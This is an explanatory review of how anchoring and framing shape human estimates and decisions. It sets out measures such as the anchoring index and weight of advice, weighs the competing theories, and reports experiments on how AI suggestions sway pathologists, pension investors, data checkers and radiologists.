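# How AI suggestions anchor and frame human decisions and moral judgements

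## What are anchoring and framing, and how are they measured?

The anchoring effect is the shift of a judgement towards a value or answer, called the anchor, that a person encountered before judging. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts in different words. Software that offers estimates, recommendations and advice now exposes people to anchors and frames as they decide. Researchers who study its influence mostly borrow their methods from older experiments that did not involve computers.

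In the best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants. The wheel looked random, but they had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, contrasts this design with a quiz question about whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 75 when he died. Someone who hears the Elvis question may suspect that the questioner picked 75 for a reason. A spin of a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has on an answer is an error. Outside the laboratory,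 most anchors do carry some information, so "anchoring effect" here means the shift in an answer, whether or not that shift is an error.

To put a size on the effect, researchers divide the distance between the two groups' answers by the distance between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (median of high-anchor group − median of low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the groups' medians are as far apart as the anchors. Results generally fall between 0 and 1, according to *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment*, which applied the index to guesses about prices.

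An anchoring index depends on the anchors chosen, so an experimenter who picks implausible numbers will get a different result from one who picks plausible ones. To make anchors about equally extreme across questions, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first put their questions to a calibration group that saw no anchors. They then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's estimates and the high anchor at the 85th. They could also restate any anchored estimate as a percentile of the unanchored ones, which let them pool questions with different units.

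If a study includes an unanchored group, researchers can also measure each anchor's effect separately. They divide the distance from the unanchored median to the anchored median by the distance from the unanchored median to the anchor. Suppose people who never saw the wheel would have given a median of 30%. The index would be (45 − 30) / (65 − 30), or 0.43, for the high anchor and (25 − 30) / (10 − 30), or 0.25, for the low anchor. A single figure of 0.36 would hide this difference. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* used this formula, but people in its preliminary survey found it hard to estimate the prevalence of these diseases without a hint, so the researchers substituted an official prevalence figure for the unanchored median. An index calculated this way combines the anchor's effect with any error people would have made without an anchor.

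### The two questions

Most anchoring experiments follow the order of the wheel study, in which participants first compare a quantity with the anchor and then estimate it. *Anchoring Revisited* (Grau and Bohner, 2014) gives the example of asking whether the Eiffel Tower is higher or lower than some number of metres, and then asking for its exact height. Psychologists still disagree about why the estimate moves towards the anchor, and the size of the effect varies from task to task.

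The comparison question itself seems to influence people. Grau and Bohner put 25 general-knowledge questions to 106 students, with anchors set above and below the average answers of an earlier group that had seen no anchors. When the anchors lay one standard deviation from that average, about 16% of replies to the comparison question should have fallen beyond the anchor (higher than the high one or lower than the low one) if it had no effect. In fact 27% did, so the anchor seems to have moved people before they gave an estimate. The wording "higher or lower" also implies that the anchor is wrong. The students took this into account, and only three of 2,650 possible estimates matched the anchor exactly. An adviser, by contrast, offers a number as the answer, and a person can simply adopt it, so results from the two-question procedure do not carry over to advice without further evidence.

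### Framing

The standard example of framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", while Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain outcome of Program A and 28% chose the gamble of Program B.

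A second group, of 155, read the same story with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under Program C "400 people will die", and under Program D there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain outcome, and 78% chose the gamble. A and C describe the same result, as do B and D. The simplest measure of the framing effect is the difference in the share choosing the certain programme, here 72 − 22, or 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Readers told that the disease threatens 600 people can work out the fate of the other 400, although "200 people will be saved" leaves it unstated.

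Their explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, and that each additional unit gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. For illustration, if subjective value grew with the square root of the number of lives, saving 200 people for certain would be worth about 14.1 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 would be worth a third of 24.5, or about 8.2, so people would choose the certain option. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths would count as −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths as about −16.3, so people would choose the gamble. The full theory, prospect theory, adds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

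Tversky and Kahneman use the term "decision frame" for a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies that belong to a choice. Wording, habits and norms shape the frame, and the way options are grouped can too. In one of their problems, 150 people saw two pairs of options together and chose one option from each pair. The most popular combination, which 73% picked, amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the combination that amounted to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When a new group of 86 people saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

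### The judge-advisor experiment

The judge-advisor experiment can show how far a particular person moved, which the wheel and the disease problem cannot, because each person saw only one version of those. A participant, the "judge", gives an estimate, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. In the design that *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) describes, the adviser may be one person, several people or an algorithm, and need not argue for the number.

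The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 20 points, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. Staying at 40 gives a weight of 0, and adopting 60 gives 1. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average weights of 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality.

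The ratio can also fall below 0 or above 1. If the same person answers 35 after seeing 60, the weight is −5 / 20, or −0.25, because they moved away from the advice, perhaps out of distrust. A final answer of 65 overshoots the advice and gives 25 / 20, or 1.25. If the advice is 40, the same as the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

Researchers handle such cases differently, and their choices can change the result. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that weights above 1 occur in about 6% of cases in the literature, and it followed common practice by setting them to 1. It also calculated the ratio from absolute distances, so a judge who moves away from the advice, from 40 to 35, scores +0.25, the same as one who moves 5 towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stuck on Suggestions* that cutting off extreme values can hide the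 true extent of anchoring.

Advice that lies very close to the first estimate causes a less obvious problem. A judge who starts at 40, sees 41 and ends at 43 has a weight of 3, although the whole revision was three points. Averaged with the earlier weight of 0.5, this gives 1.75, which describes neither answer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports one summary that drops every case with a gap of less than five units and cuts the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. Its main estimates come from a different method, which fits one weight to all the cases together by choosing the value *w* that minimises the sum of the squares of

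(final − first) − *w* × (advice − first)

Before any limits on *w* are applied, the solution is an average of the individual weights in which each counts in proportion to the square of its gap. In the example the gaps are 20 and 1, so the fitted weight is (400 × 0.5 + 1 × 3) / 401, or about 0.51, and the three-point wobble has little effect. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, go further and propose replacing the ratios with regression models.

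Advice can affect a judge even when its weight is 0. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments and found that judges often kept their first estimate when the advice was near it, but became more confident that they were right, which the formula does not measure. They also found lower weights for very near and very distant advice than for advice in between, so the average weight depends partly on the distances the experimenter chooses.

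The weight of advice is calculated like the one-anchor index, but with the person's own first estimate instead of the unanchored group's median. However, people don't treat advice and arbitrary anchors the same way. In four experiments, Hütter and Fiedler (2019, *Advice taking under uncertainty*) presented the same information to some people as advice and to others as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still shifted their final judgements. *Assimilation to External Cues* reanalysed open data and found that advice-taking scores were reliable, while anchoring scores were largely unreliable. An anchoring experiment can therefore provide convincing evidence that a group's judgements shifted without reliably identifying which members are easily swayed.

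The judge-advisor design requires a first estimate, but in ordinary use a program may show its number before the person has formed one. In that case, researchers can compare people who saw the number with people who did not, as in the wheel study. They can also separate the two estimates in time. Rosbach and colleagues had pathology experts judge images alone and then, after a two-week break, judge them again with an AI system's estimates on display.

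### What an AI can supply

A suggestion is any number, recommendation, wording or option that an outside source offers to a person making a decision. Suppose a doctor is treating a patient with chest pain, and a program has analyzed the patient's records. The program might give a number, such as a 12% risk of a heart attack within a month. It might recommend admitting the patient, or list options such as admission, discharge with a follow-up visit, or a repeat blood test in three hours. Or it might influence the doctor through wording alone, by reporting that 88 in 100 such patients will not have a heart attack rather than that 12 in 100 will. A single paragraph from a chatbot can do all of this at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which part influenced the reader.

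These suggestions call for different measurements. Weight of advice works for numerical advice, but a doctor can't move partway towards a recommendation to admit or discharge a patient, and has nothing to change if it matches their first choice. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), which used yes-or-no decisions, therefore showed participants the advice only when it contradicted their first answer. In a trial run with ten students, nobody had changed their mind after advice that agreed with them. The natural measure in such a study is how often people switch after seeing contradictory advice. To measure the effect of wording, researchers compare groups that read different versions, as in the disease problem. A list may change a person's option set, which is the set of actions they consider when deciding or when judging someone else. To detect that change, researchers have to find out which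 actions people had in mind without the list, as well as which one they chose.

### Automation bias and moral attribution

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Rosbach and colleagues use the standard names for these, commission errors and omission errors. A strict test counts the cases in which a person judged correctly alone and then accepted a wrong output. Many authors treat anchoring on a machine's output as part of automation bias, but anchoring can occur without it. A person who moves from 40 to 50 after a program proposes 60 shows the same anchoring effect whatever the true value is. The move is an improvement, not automation bias, if the true value is 60, but an error caused by the program's output if it is 40.

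Moral attribution is a judgement that assigns blame, praise or responsibility to someone or something. It differs from judging whether an act was right or wrong, since one can think an act wrong and still excuse a person who acted under threat. Suppose the doctor sends the patient home and the patient dies. An observer might blame the doctor, the hospital, the company that built the program, or all three to different degrees. The repeat blood test is a counterfactual alternative, something the doctor could have done instead. To learn whether mentioning it changes blame, a researcher could give two groups accounts of the case that differ only in whether they mention the test, then compare the groups' ratings of the doctor's blame.

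## Why do anchors work, and how strong is the effect?

Psychologists agree more about the size of the anchoring effect than about its cause. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten in *Management Science*, pools 2,601 results, including 1,280 from comparisons between a high anchor and a low one. The average effect is large, with a Hedges' g of 0.825 (95% CI 0.765 to 0.884).

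Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' mean answers, divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. Suppose one group estimates the length of a river after seeing a high anchor, another does so after seeing a low anchor, and the standard deviation within each group is 500 km. A g of 0.825 puts the two means about 410 km apart. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 80% of the high-anchor group will give estimates above the low-anchor group's mean, compared with 50% if the anchors made no difference. A random member of the high-anchor group will give a higher estimate than a random member of the low-anchor group about 72% of the time.

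The anchoring index for the same result would be the shift in people's answers divided by the distance between the anchors. If the river anchors were 1,000 km apart, a shift of 410 km would give an index of 0.41. If they were 4,000 km apart, the same shift would give only about 0.10. The value of g depends instead on how much people's answers vary, so it can be large even when the shift is small compared with the distance between the anchors.

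Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, which inflates averages of this kind. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect stayed large after they corrected for it. An earlier preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes the reduction from correcting for bias as small. Results also varied widely across studies, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences rather than sampling error. The narrow confidence interval applies to the average, so a particular anchor may have a much larger or smaller effect.

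Some anchors had weak effects or none. These included random numbers, anchors from a different dimension (such as a weight that people see before estimating a length), and incidental numbers, which people come across without comparing them with anything. Replication Index's 2021 blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* accepts that hearing about a $5 million car can raise people's guesses about the price of a BMW, but rejects the more controversial claim that an irrelevant number can act as an anchor merely by being in view. David Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2020 through a meta-analysis and new experiments.

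### Five explanations

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too early. In Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich's later account, people check whether the anchor is a plausible answer and, if it isn't, adjust in steps until they reach a value that seems plausible. For example, Jacowitz and Kahneman asked about the height of the tallest redwood, and a later German version of the question used anchors of 20 and 168 metres. If someone finds anything from 80 to 130 metres plausible, they will stop near 80 when they start from 20 and near 130 when they start from 168. The effect should be smaller for people who know the subject well, because their plausible range is narrower, and larger for people who are rushed or distracted, because they may stop before they reach that range.

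Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote the loop as a formula for how far a person has moved after *t* seconds:

adjustment = (steps completed by time *t*, up to a fixed maximum) × (size of a step)

Someone who moves down from 168 metres by 10 metres every two seconds and stops after five steps will be at 138 metres after seven seconds and 118 after ten. A seven-second limit would leave their answer 20 metres closer to the anchor. Someone who takes a step every half-second would finish in two and a half seconds, so the same limit would have no effect. The theory does not specify the pace, which makes it hard to refute with a single time limit.

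A second theory, the selective accessibility model, attributes anchoring to memory. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) explain in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* that a person first supposes the answer might equal the anchor, then looks for knowledge that would support this. Someone who considers whether a redwood could be 168 metres tall may think of the largest trees they have seen or read about. Those trees remain easy to recall when they make their own estimate. In this model, the effect depends largely on asking people to compare the answer with the anchor, so it should be weaker if the experimenter leaves that question out.

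Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's scale distortion theory holds that the anchor changes how people use the scale, not what they believe about the tree. After thinking about 168 metres, people find 90 metres a modest height, so they give a larger number for the same mental picture. If so, the anchor should change answers in metres but not other measures of their beliefs. It should also have less effect on a scale with fixed limits, which leaves less room for distortion.

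People may also take the anchor as a hint. Someone might suspect, for example, that the Elvis Presley question mentions 75 for a reason. In a related account by Duane Wegener and colleagues, the anchor works like a persuasive message, and its influence depends on factors such as how credible the source is and how carefully the recipient thinks about the message. If either account is right, relevant anchors from credible sources should have the largest effects, numbers that people know to be random should have little influence, and absurd values should have less influence than plausible ones.

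Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) accept that people stop adjusting early but argue that this can be a good use of limited time and effort. They worked out the mathematics in a companion paper, *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. Suppose each step of adjustment halves a person's expected error, which starts at 40 metres. The first three steps would remove 20, 10 and 5 metres of error. If the effort of each step is as bad as 6 metres of error, the person should take two steps and stop with an expected error of 10 metres. If it is as bad as 12 metres, they should stop after one. In two experiments, Lieder and colleagues found that people adjusted less when taking time was penalised and more when errors were penalised. This held both for anchors people generated themselves and for those the experimenters provided.

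Uncertainty from any source may strengthen anchoring. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2021) distinguishes the bias that an anchor introduces from noise, the random variation in a person's judgement. Judgements of larger quantities are noisier, so a wider range of answers seems plausible and the bias has more influence. In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, Lee and Morewedge found that anchoring effects grew with the size of the quantity. Participants' tasks included counting dots and stating the most they would pay for hotels and donuts.

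### Load, time pressure and adjustment

Published studies differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to choose between these explanations by comparing the studies. For example, a study that pays participants for accuracy may also use unusual questions. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* therefore varied study features experimentally, in a preregistered project with 1,968 participants.

Anchoring effects were larger when the anchors were more extreme and when another task took up part of people's attention (cognitive load). They were smaller when the anchors were less informative about the answer, when people received help intended to reduce the bias, and when people felt they knew more about the subject. Using precise rather than round anchors made little or no difference, and neither did paying people for accuracy, putting a page break before the estimate, or telling people whether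 the answer was above or below the anchor.

According to the metastudy, adjustment and noise explain this pattern best, and there is less support for selective accessibility or for the view of anchors as persuasive messages. The result for extreme anchors is especially hard to explain as persuasion, since a less believable number should persuade fewer people. The lack of a clear effect of payment is a problem for Lieder and colleagues' theory, which implies that people will adjust further when accuracy is worth more. Schley and Weingarten did find smaller anchoring effects in studies that offered incentives, but those studies may also have differed in other ways.

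Röseler and colleagues tested the adjustment theory by putting people under time pressure, in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after being told whether the true length was above or below an anchor, which was about half or twice the true length. Some participants had two minutes for 30 rivers, less than anyone in a trial run had needed, and the researchers analysed the first six answers. The limit cut the median time for the task from 266 to 124 seconds. On average, estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low anchors by 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

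In another of the studies, 368 people answered some of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions after seeing anchors presented as another participant's answers. A seven-second limit reduced the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds. Röseler and colleagues found a large anchoring effect with and without the limit, and no reliable difference between the two. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

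The other two studies are weaker evidence against the theory than the combined figure suggests, because neither found a normal anchoring effect that time pressure could increase. In one, 290 people marked distances between cities on a line, and raising an anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. In the other, 60 people chose between two possible counts of the letter "b" in a grid of letters, and a hint had no detectable effect on their choices. The study with the seven-second limit also has a weakness, because Röseler and colleagues excluded 52 people who missed the deadline, and the limit may have affected those people most.

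The metastudy counts the effect of cognitive load as evidence for adjustment, while Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the adjustment theory. These conclusions do not necessarily contradict each other, because load and time pressure are different tests. People with a deadline may adjust faster and get just as far, whereas a second task leaves them less attention for every step. Load could also strengthen anchoring by making judgements noisier or by making each step take more effort, so the metastudy's result does not show that people move step by step from the anchor.

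Röseler and colleagues still consider adjustment the most promising basis for a theory, but they reject the assumption that people adjust in only one direction. They suggest that people may move too far from the anchor and then come back, in which case extra time would allow more adjustments without moving the final estimate farther from the anchor. This would also explain why some earlier replications found no effect of cognitive load, but not why the metastudy found one. Selective accessibility fits the metastudy's results poorly, and Röseler and colleagues regard it as already falsified, citing failures to replicate its main findings.

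### Damages and prison sentences

Courts often have to turn a judgement about harm or guilt into a sum of money or a number of years, with little guidance. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of such decisions, with 8,549 participants. The effect, measured as Cohen's d (Hedges' g without the small-sample correction), was 0.58 between people who saw an anchor and people who saw none, and 0.91 between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one. After a correction for publication bias, the figures fell to 0.40 and 0.62. The second effect is probably larger because it includes a shift in each direction. The researchers add that people without an anchor may think of their own numbers, which makes their answers more varied.

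The amount a plaintiff demanded had an effect of 0.82 compared with no anchor, while a defendant's counteroffer had an effect of only 0.24. Legal limits on damages had an effect of 0.99, so a cap meant to limit awards may raise some of them. The estimates for counteroffers and caps rest on only four and five results, respectively. Legal professionals, about a quarter of the participants, showed slightly smaller effects than laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant.

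Irrelevant anchors also influenced these decisions, including awards on a television court show, the cost of courtroom renovations and a prison term suggested by a student. Compared with no anchor, irrelevant anchors had an effect size of 0.52 and relevant anchors 0.59. In experiments by Birte Englich and colleagues, people moved their sentences towards a prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was random. If people treated anchors only as hints, a random demand should have had no influence.

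Very few of these experiments varied relevance directly, and their results conflict. In one by Andreas Glöckner and Birte Englich, the effect of high versus low anchors was 1.49 when the anchors were relevant and 0.74 when they were not. Each comparison had 44 people, and the confidence intervals overlap. In their other experiment, which compared anchors with no anchor, the irrelevant anchor had about as much effect as the relevant ones.

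The legal studies give little support to selective accessibility or scale distortion. Asking people to compare the answer with the anchor did not reliably increase the effect, although selective accessibility implies it should. Scales with fixed limits were associated with larger effects in one set of studies and smaller effects in the other, whereas scale distortion predicts smaller effects in both. Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein did report one finding that fits scale distortion, which is that a higher demand increased the damages people awarded without changing how badly they thought the plaintiff had suffered.

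### Willingness to pay

Anchors interest economists because a person's willingness to pay is supposed to reflect stable preferences. In a typical experiment, people say whether they would buy an item for a certain amount, such as the last two digits of their social security number, and then name the most they would pay. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices, using the correlation between the anchor and the price people named. They found a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments had reported.

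Li and colleagues found that random anchors had less influence than anchors that might carry some information, such as the price another person had paid. Anchors also had less influence when they were a different kind of quantity from the answer. In one study, for example, people valued a meal at a restaurant called either "Studio 17" or "Studio 97", and in another the anchor was a tax rate in per cent. Anchors changed selling prices less than buying prices, perhaps because sellers think about what others would pay, while buyers have to rely on their own tastes. Like the metastudy, Li and colleagues found no clear effect of financial incentives. Their results for random and mismatched anchors are correlational because they compared separate studies, but these results agree with Schley and Weingarten's.

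### Anchors from a source that looks informed

An AI system's estimate is usually a direct answer to the question a person is considering, in the right unit and apparently informed. In the meta-analyses, anchors with these features have stronger effects. The theories differ on how much the source's apparent knowledge should matter.

If people take anchors as hints, they should move further towards a number from an AI than towards the same number from a wheel of fortune, and further still if they believe the AI is accurate. The adjustment theory can lead to the same prediction. In that theory, people first check whether the anchor is plausible, and someone who trusts the source may accept the number at once and never adjust. On Lieder and colleagues' account, a person who expects the number to be nearly right has little to gain from more thought, so they should stop early, especially if they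 are busy or a mistake would matter little to them.

Under selective accessibility, an AI that explains its estimate could strengthen the effect by supplying facts that fit the number, so people don't have to recall those facts themselves. Under scale distortion, a given number should change how people use the scale by the same amount whether it comes from an AI or the spin of a wheel.

An experimenter could separate these influences by repeating Hütter and Fiedler's comparison of advice with arbitrary anchors, using an AI as the adviser. If people believe the number is random, any shift in their answers cannot come from trust in its source. Any additional shift among people told that the number came from an AI would be the effect of that description.

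Direct evidence about informativeness is more limited than the theories might suggest. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two preregistered experiments with 567 people, some of whom received training before a visual estimation task. Trained participants showed smaller anchoring effects, and extreme anchors had larger effects, but the results on relevance were inconclusive. The metastudy did find that less diagnostic anchors had less effect. *50 Years of Anchoring*, which includes the same experiment, describes this as a difference between anchors from the same dimension as the answer and anchors from a different one. People therefore seem to respond to whether a number is relevant to the question, but this comparison did not vary how much they trusted its source.

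## How far do an AI's numbers and recommendations move people, and does it matter that the source is an AI?

When an AI system gives people a number, they typically move between a third and a half of the way towards it. This is close to the average weights of 0.32 to 0.48 that Bailey and colleagues found for advisers of all kinds. But people might have moved some of that distance without the AI, and experiments differ in how well they rule that out.

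### Tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues asked 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other staff member who works with tissue samples to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. More than half of the participants had over 15 years of experience. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test may miss a mutation if a sample contains too little tumour DNA. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen, along with its markings of individual cells and some example images. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

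The AI was a working system with realistic faults, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. Participants' average error still fell when they had the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the limit. They always had the AI in the second round, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

To measure the AI's influence, Rosbach and colleagues fitted one equation to all 560 pairs of judgements, with a constant that could differ between participants:

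final estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Ignoring the constant, someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. Participants with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had felt more confident in their first estimates. Under time pressure, participants gave the AI's estimate more weight (0.48, up from 0.41) and their own first estimate less (0.50, down from 0.57). Röseler and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable effect of time pressure on anchoring in four studies.

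The researchers also counted mistakes. One common method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so they treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 67 of the 560 cases, participants switched to the AI's side of that line, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The study measures automation bias by these 38 wrong switches, about 7% of all cases. The time limit did not change their number, but their average error was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it.

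Average accuracy improved even though harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones. This is possible because average accuracy depends on the size of each error, while a switch is counted only when an estimate crosses the line. If the true value is 45%, a move from 70% to 55% removes 15 points of error without crossing the line, while a move from 24% to 26% crosses it but removes only 2 points. The 7% figure is a share of all 560 judgements, including those in which the AI was right and could not have caused such a mistake. The rate must have been higher among cases where the participant had been right and the AI was wrong.

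The weight of 0.44 does not isolate anchoring, because it could have been well above zero even if participants had ignored the AI. They looked at the image again in the second round, and a second look gives a somewhat different answer from the first. The AI's estimate comes from the same image, so it helps predict the second answer even if participants never see the estimate.

A simple case shows how large this problem could be. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points. Each human look and each AI estimate misses the truth by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, and nobody sees the AI's estimates. If a researcher now predicts the second look from the first look and the AI's estimate, the AI gets a weight of

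(1/15²) / (1/15² + 1/15² + 1/25²) ≈ 0.42

and so does the first look. The AI would appear to have a large influence on people who never saw its output. Real errors are not independent, since someone who overestimates the tumour cells in a crowded image will probably do so again two weeks later. That would raise the weight of the first estimate and lower the AI's, so the distortion in the real study is probably smaller than in this example. Rosbach and colleagues themselves caution that such weights are hard to interpret when the judge and the adviser have the same information.

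The other results have the same weakness. Time pressure makes human estimates noisier, and in the example above, raising the human error from 15 to 18 points lifts the AI's weight from 0.42 to 0.49 with no anchoring. Some participants would also have crossed the 25% line on a second look without any AI. In a further analysis, the AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was farther away. Participants may have been able to tell good advice from bad, but a person whose first estimate was far off is also likely to do better on a second look anyway, and will then land closer to an accurate AI. A group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how much of each result to subtract.

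### Pension portfolios

Randomly assigning people to different advice avoids this problem, because people who reconsider their answers will do so whichever advice they get. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned advice to 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who had workplace pensions and bore the investment risk themselves. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then saw an AI's recommendation next to their own allocation and chose again. They earned a small bonus based on a simulation of their final portfolio, so both return and risk affected the amount.

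The researchers had prepared two recommendations from the same product information. The aggressive one, from GPT-4 Turbo, put 60% of the balance into high-risk products, and the conservative one, from GPT-4o, put in 20%. Each participant saw one of the two, without learning which model had produced it. The final share in high-risk products was 13.7 percentage points larger in the group that saw the aggressive recommendation than in the other group, after adjustment for where people had started. The recommendations differed by 40 points, so about 34% of that difference appeared in people's final portfolios.

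To do the same for all eleven products at once, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations:

position = (A − C) · (P − C) / |A − C|²

Here A, C and P are lists of the eleven percentages in the aggressive, conservative and chosen portfolios. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the denominator is the squared distance between the recommendations. A portfolio's position is 0 if it matches the conservative recommendation and 1 if it matches the aggressive one. The groups' average final positions differed by 0.368 (95% CI 0.303 to 0.433), so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over to people's choices.

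Reactions varied around this average. About a fifth of participants changed nothing. Among the rest, 95% moved towards the recommendation they had seen, and on average they went about halfway. Many also made changes that the AI had not suggested. The advice affected how much risk people took, but the groups did not detectably differ in return per unit of risk.

Half of the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. About 41% of the difference passed through with the explanation and 32% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). A larger share with the explanation fits the selective accessibility model. The study had too few people to rule out a useful or harmful effect of this size, so it is weak evidence that explanations make no difference.

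People's opinions of their own portfolios may have mattered more. In Choi and colleagues' study, 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who were wrong about this had moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They were asked about this only after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice.

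The experiment gives a convincing estimate of how much one piece of AI advice can change a financial choice. It cannot show how much of that change was due to the AI label, because no participants received the same recommendations from a human adviser or as arbitrary numbers.

### Accepting or correcting an answer

Many people who work with AI check its answers rather than average them with their own. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and the workers judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They measured performance on seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

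Half of the workers, chosen at random, had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent. The extra work therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to reject any figure, without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. That reluctance would still be harmful in a job where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

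Before the seven measured tables, everyone saw three for which the AI's figures were either all correct or all wrong. Which kind they saw made no clear difference to their later judgements, perhaps because workers had to find the early errors on their own and did not notice them. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference either, which matches the weak results for payment in anchoring studies. The type of error mattered a great deal. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules, which they could recognise only if they had understood the rules.

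About 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, although sceptics rejected more correct figures. Attitudes were not assigned at random, so people who like AI may differ in other ways that affect their work. Beck and colleagues' experiment shows what makes people more or less likely to accept an AI's errors, but not how many errors people would have made alone, because no group extracted the figures without suggestions.

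### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Wrong suggestions can affect medical judgements far more than they did in the pathology study (7%). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

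Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from right ones. Measuring the harm alone requires knowing how people do without any suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included this baseline, and wrong recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy well below it.

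Doctors can also make too little use of an AI's answers. According to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, an earlier trial with 50 physicians found that access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did better on its own. The physicians would probably have done better if they had adopted its answers more often.

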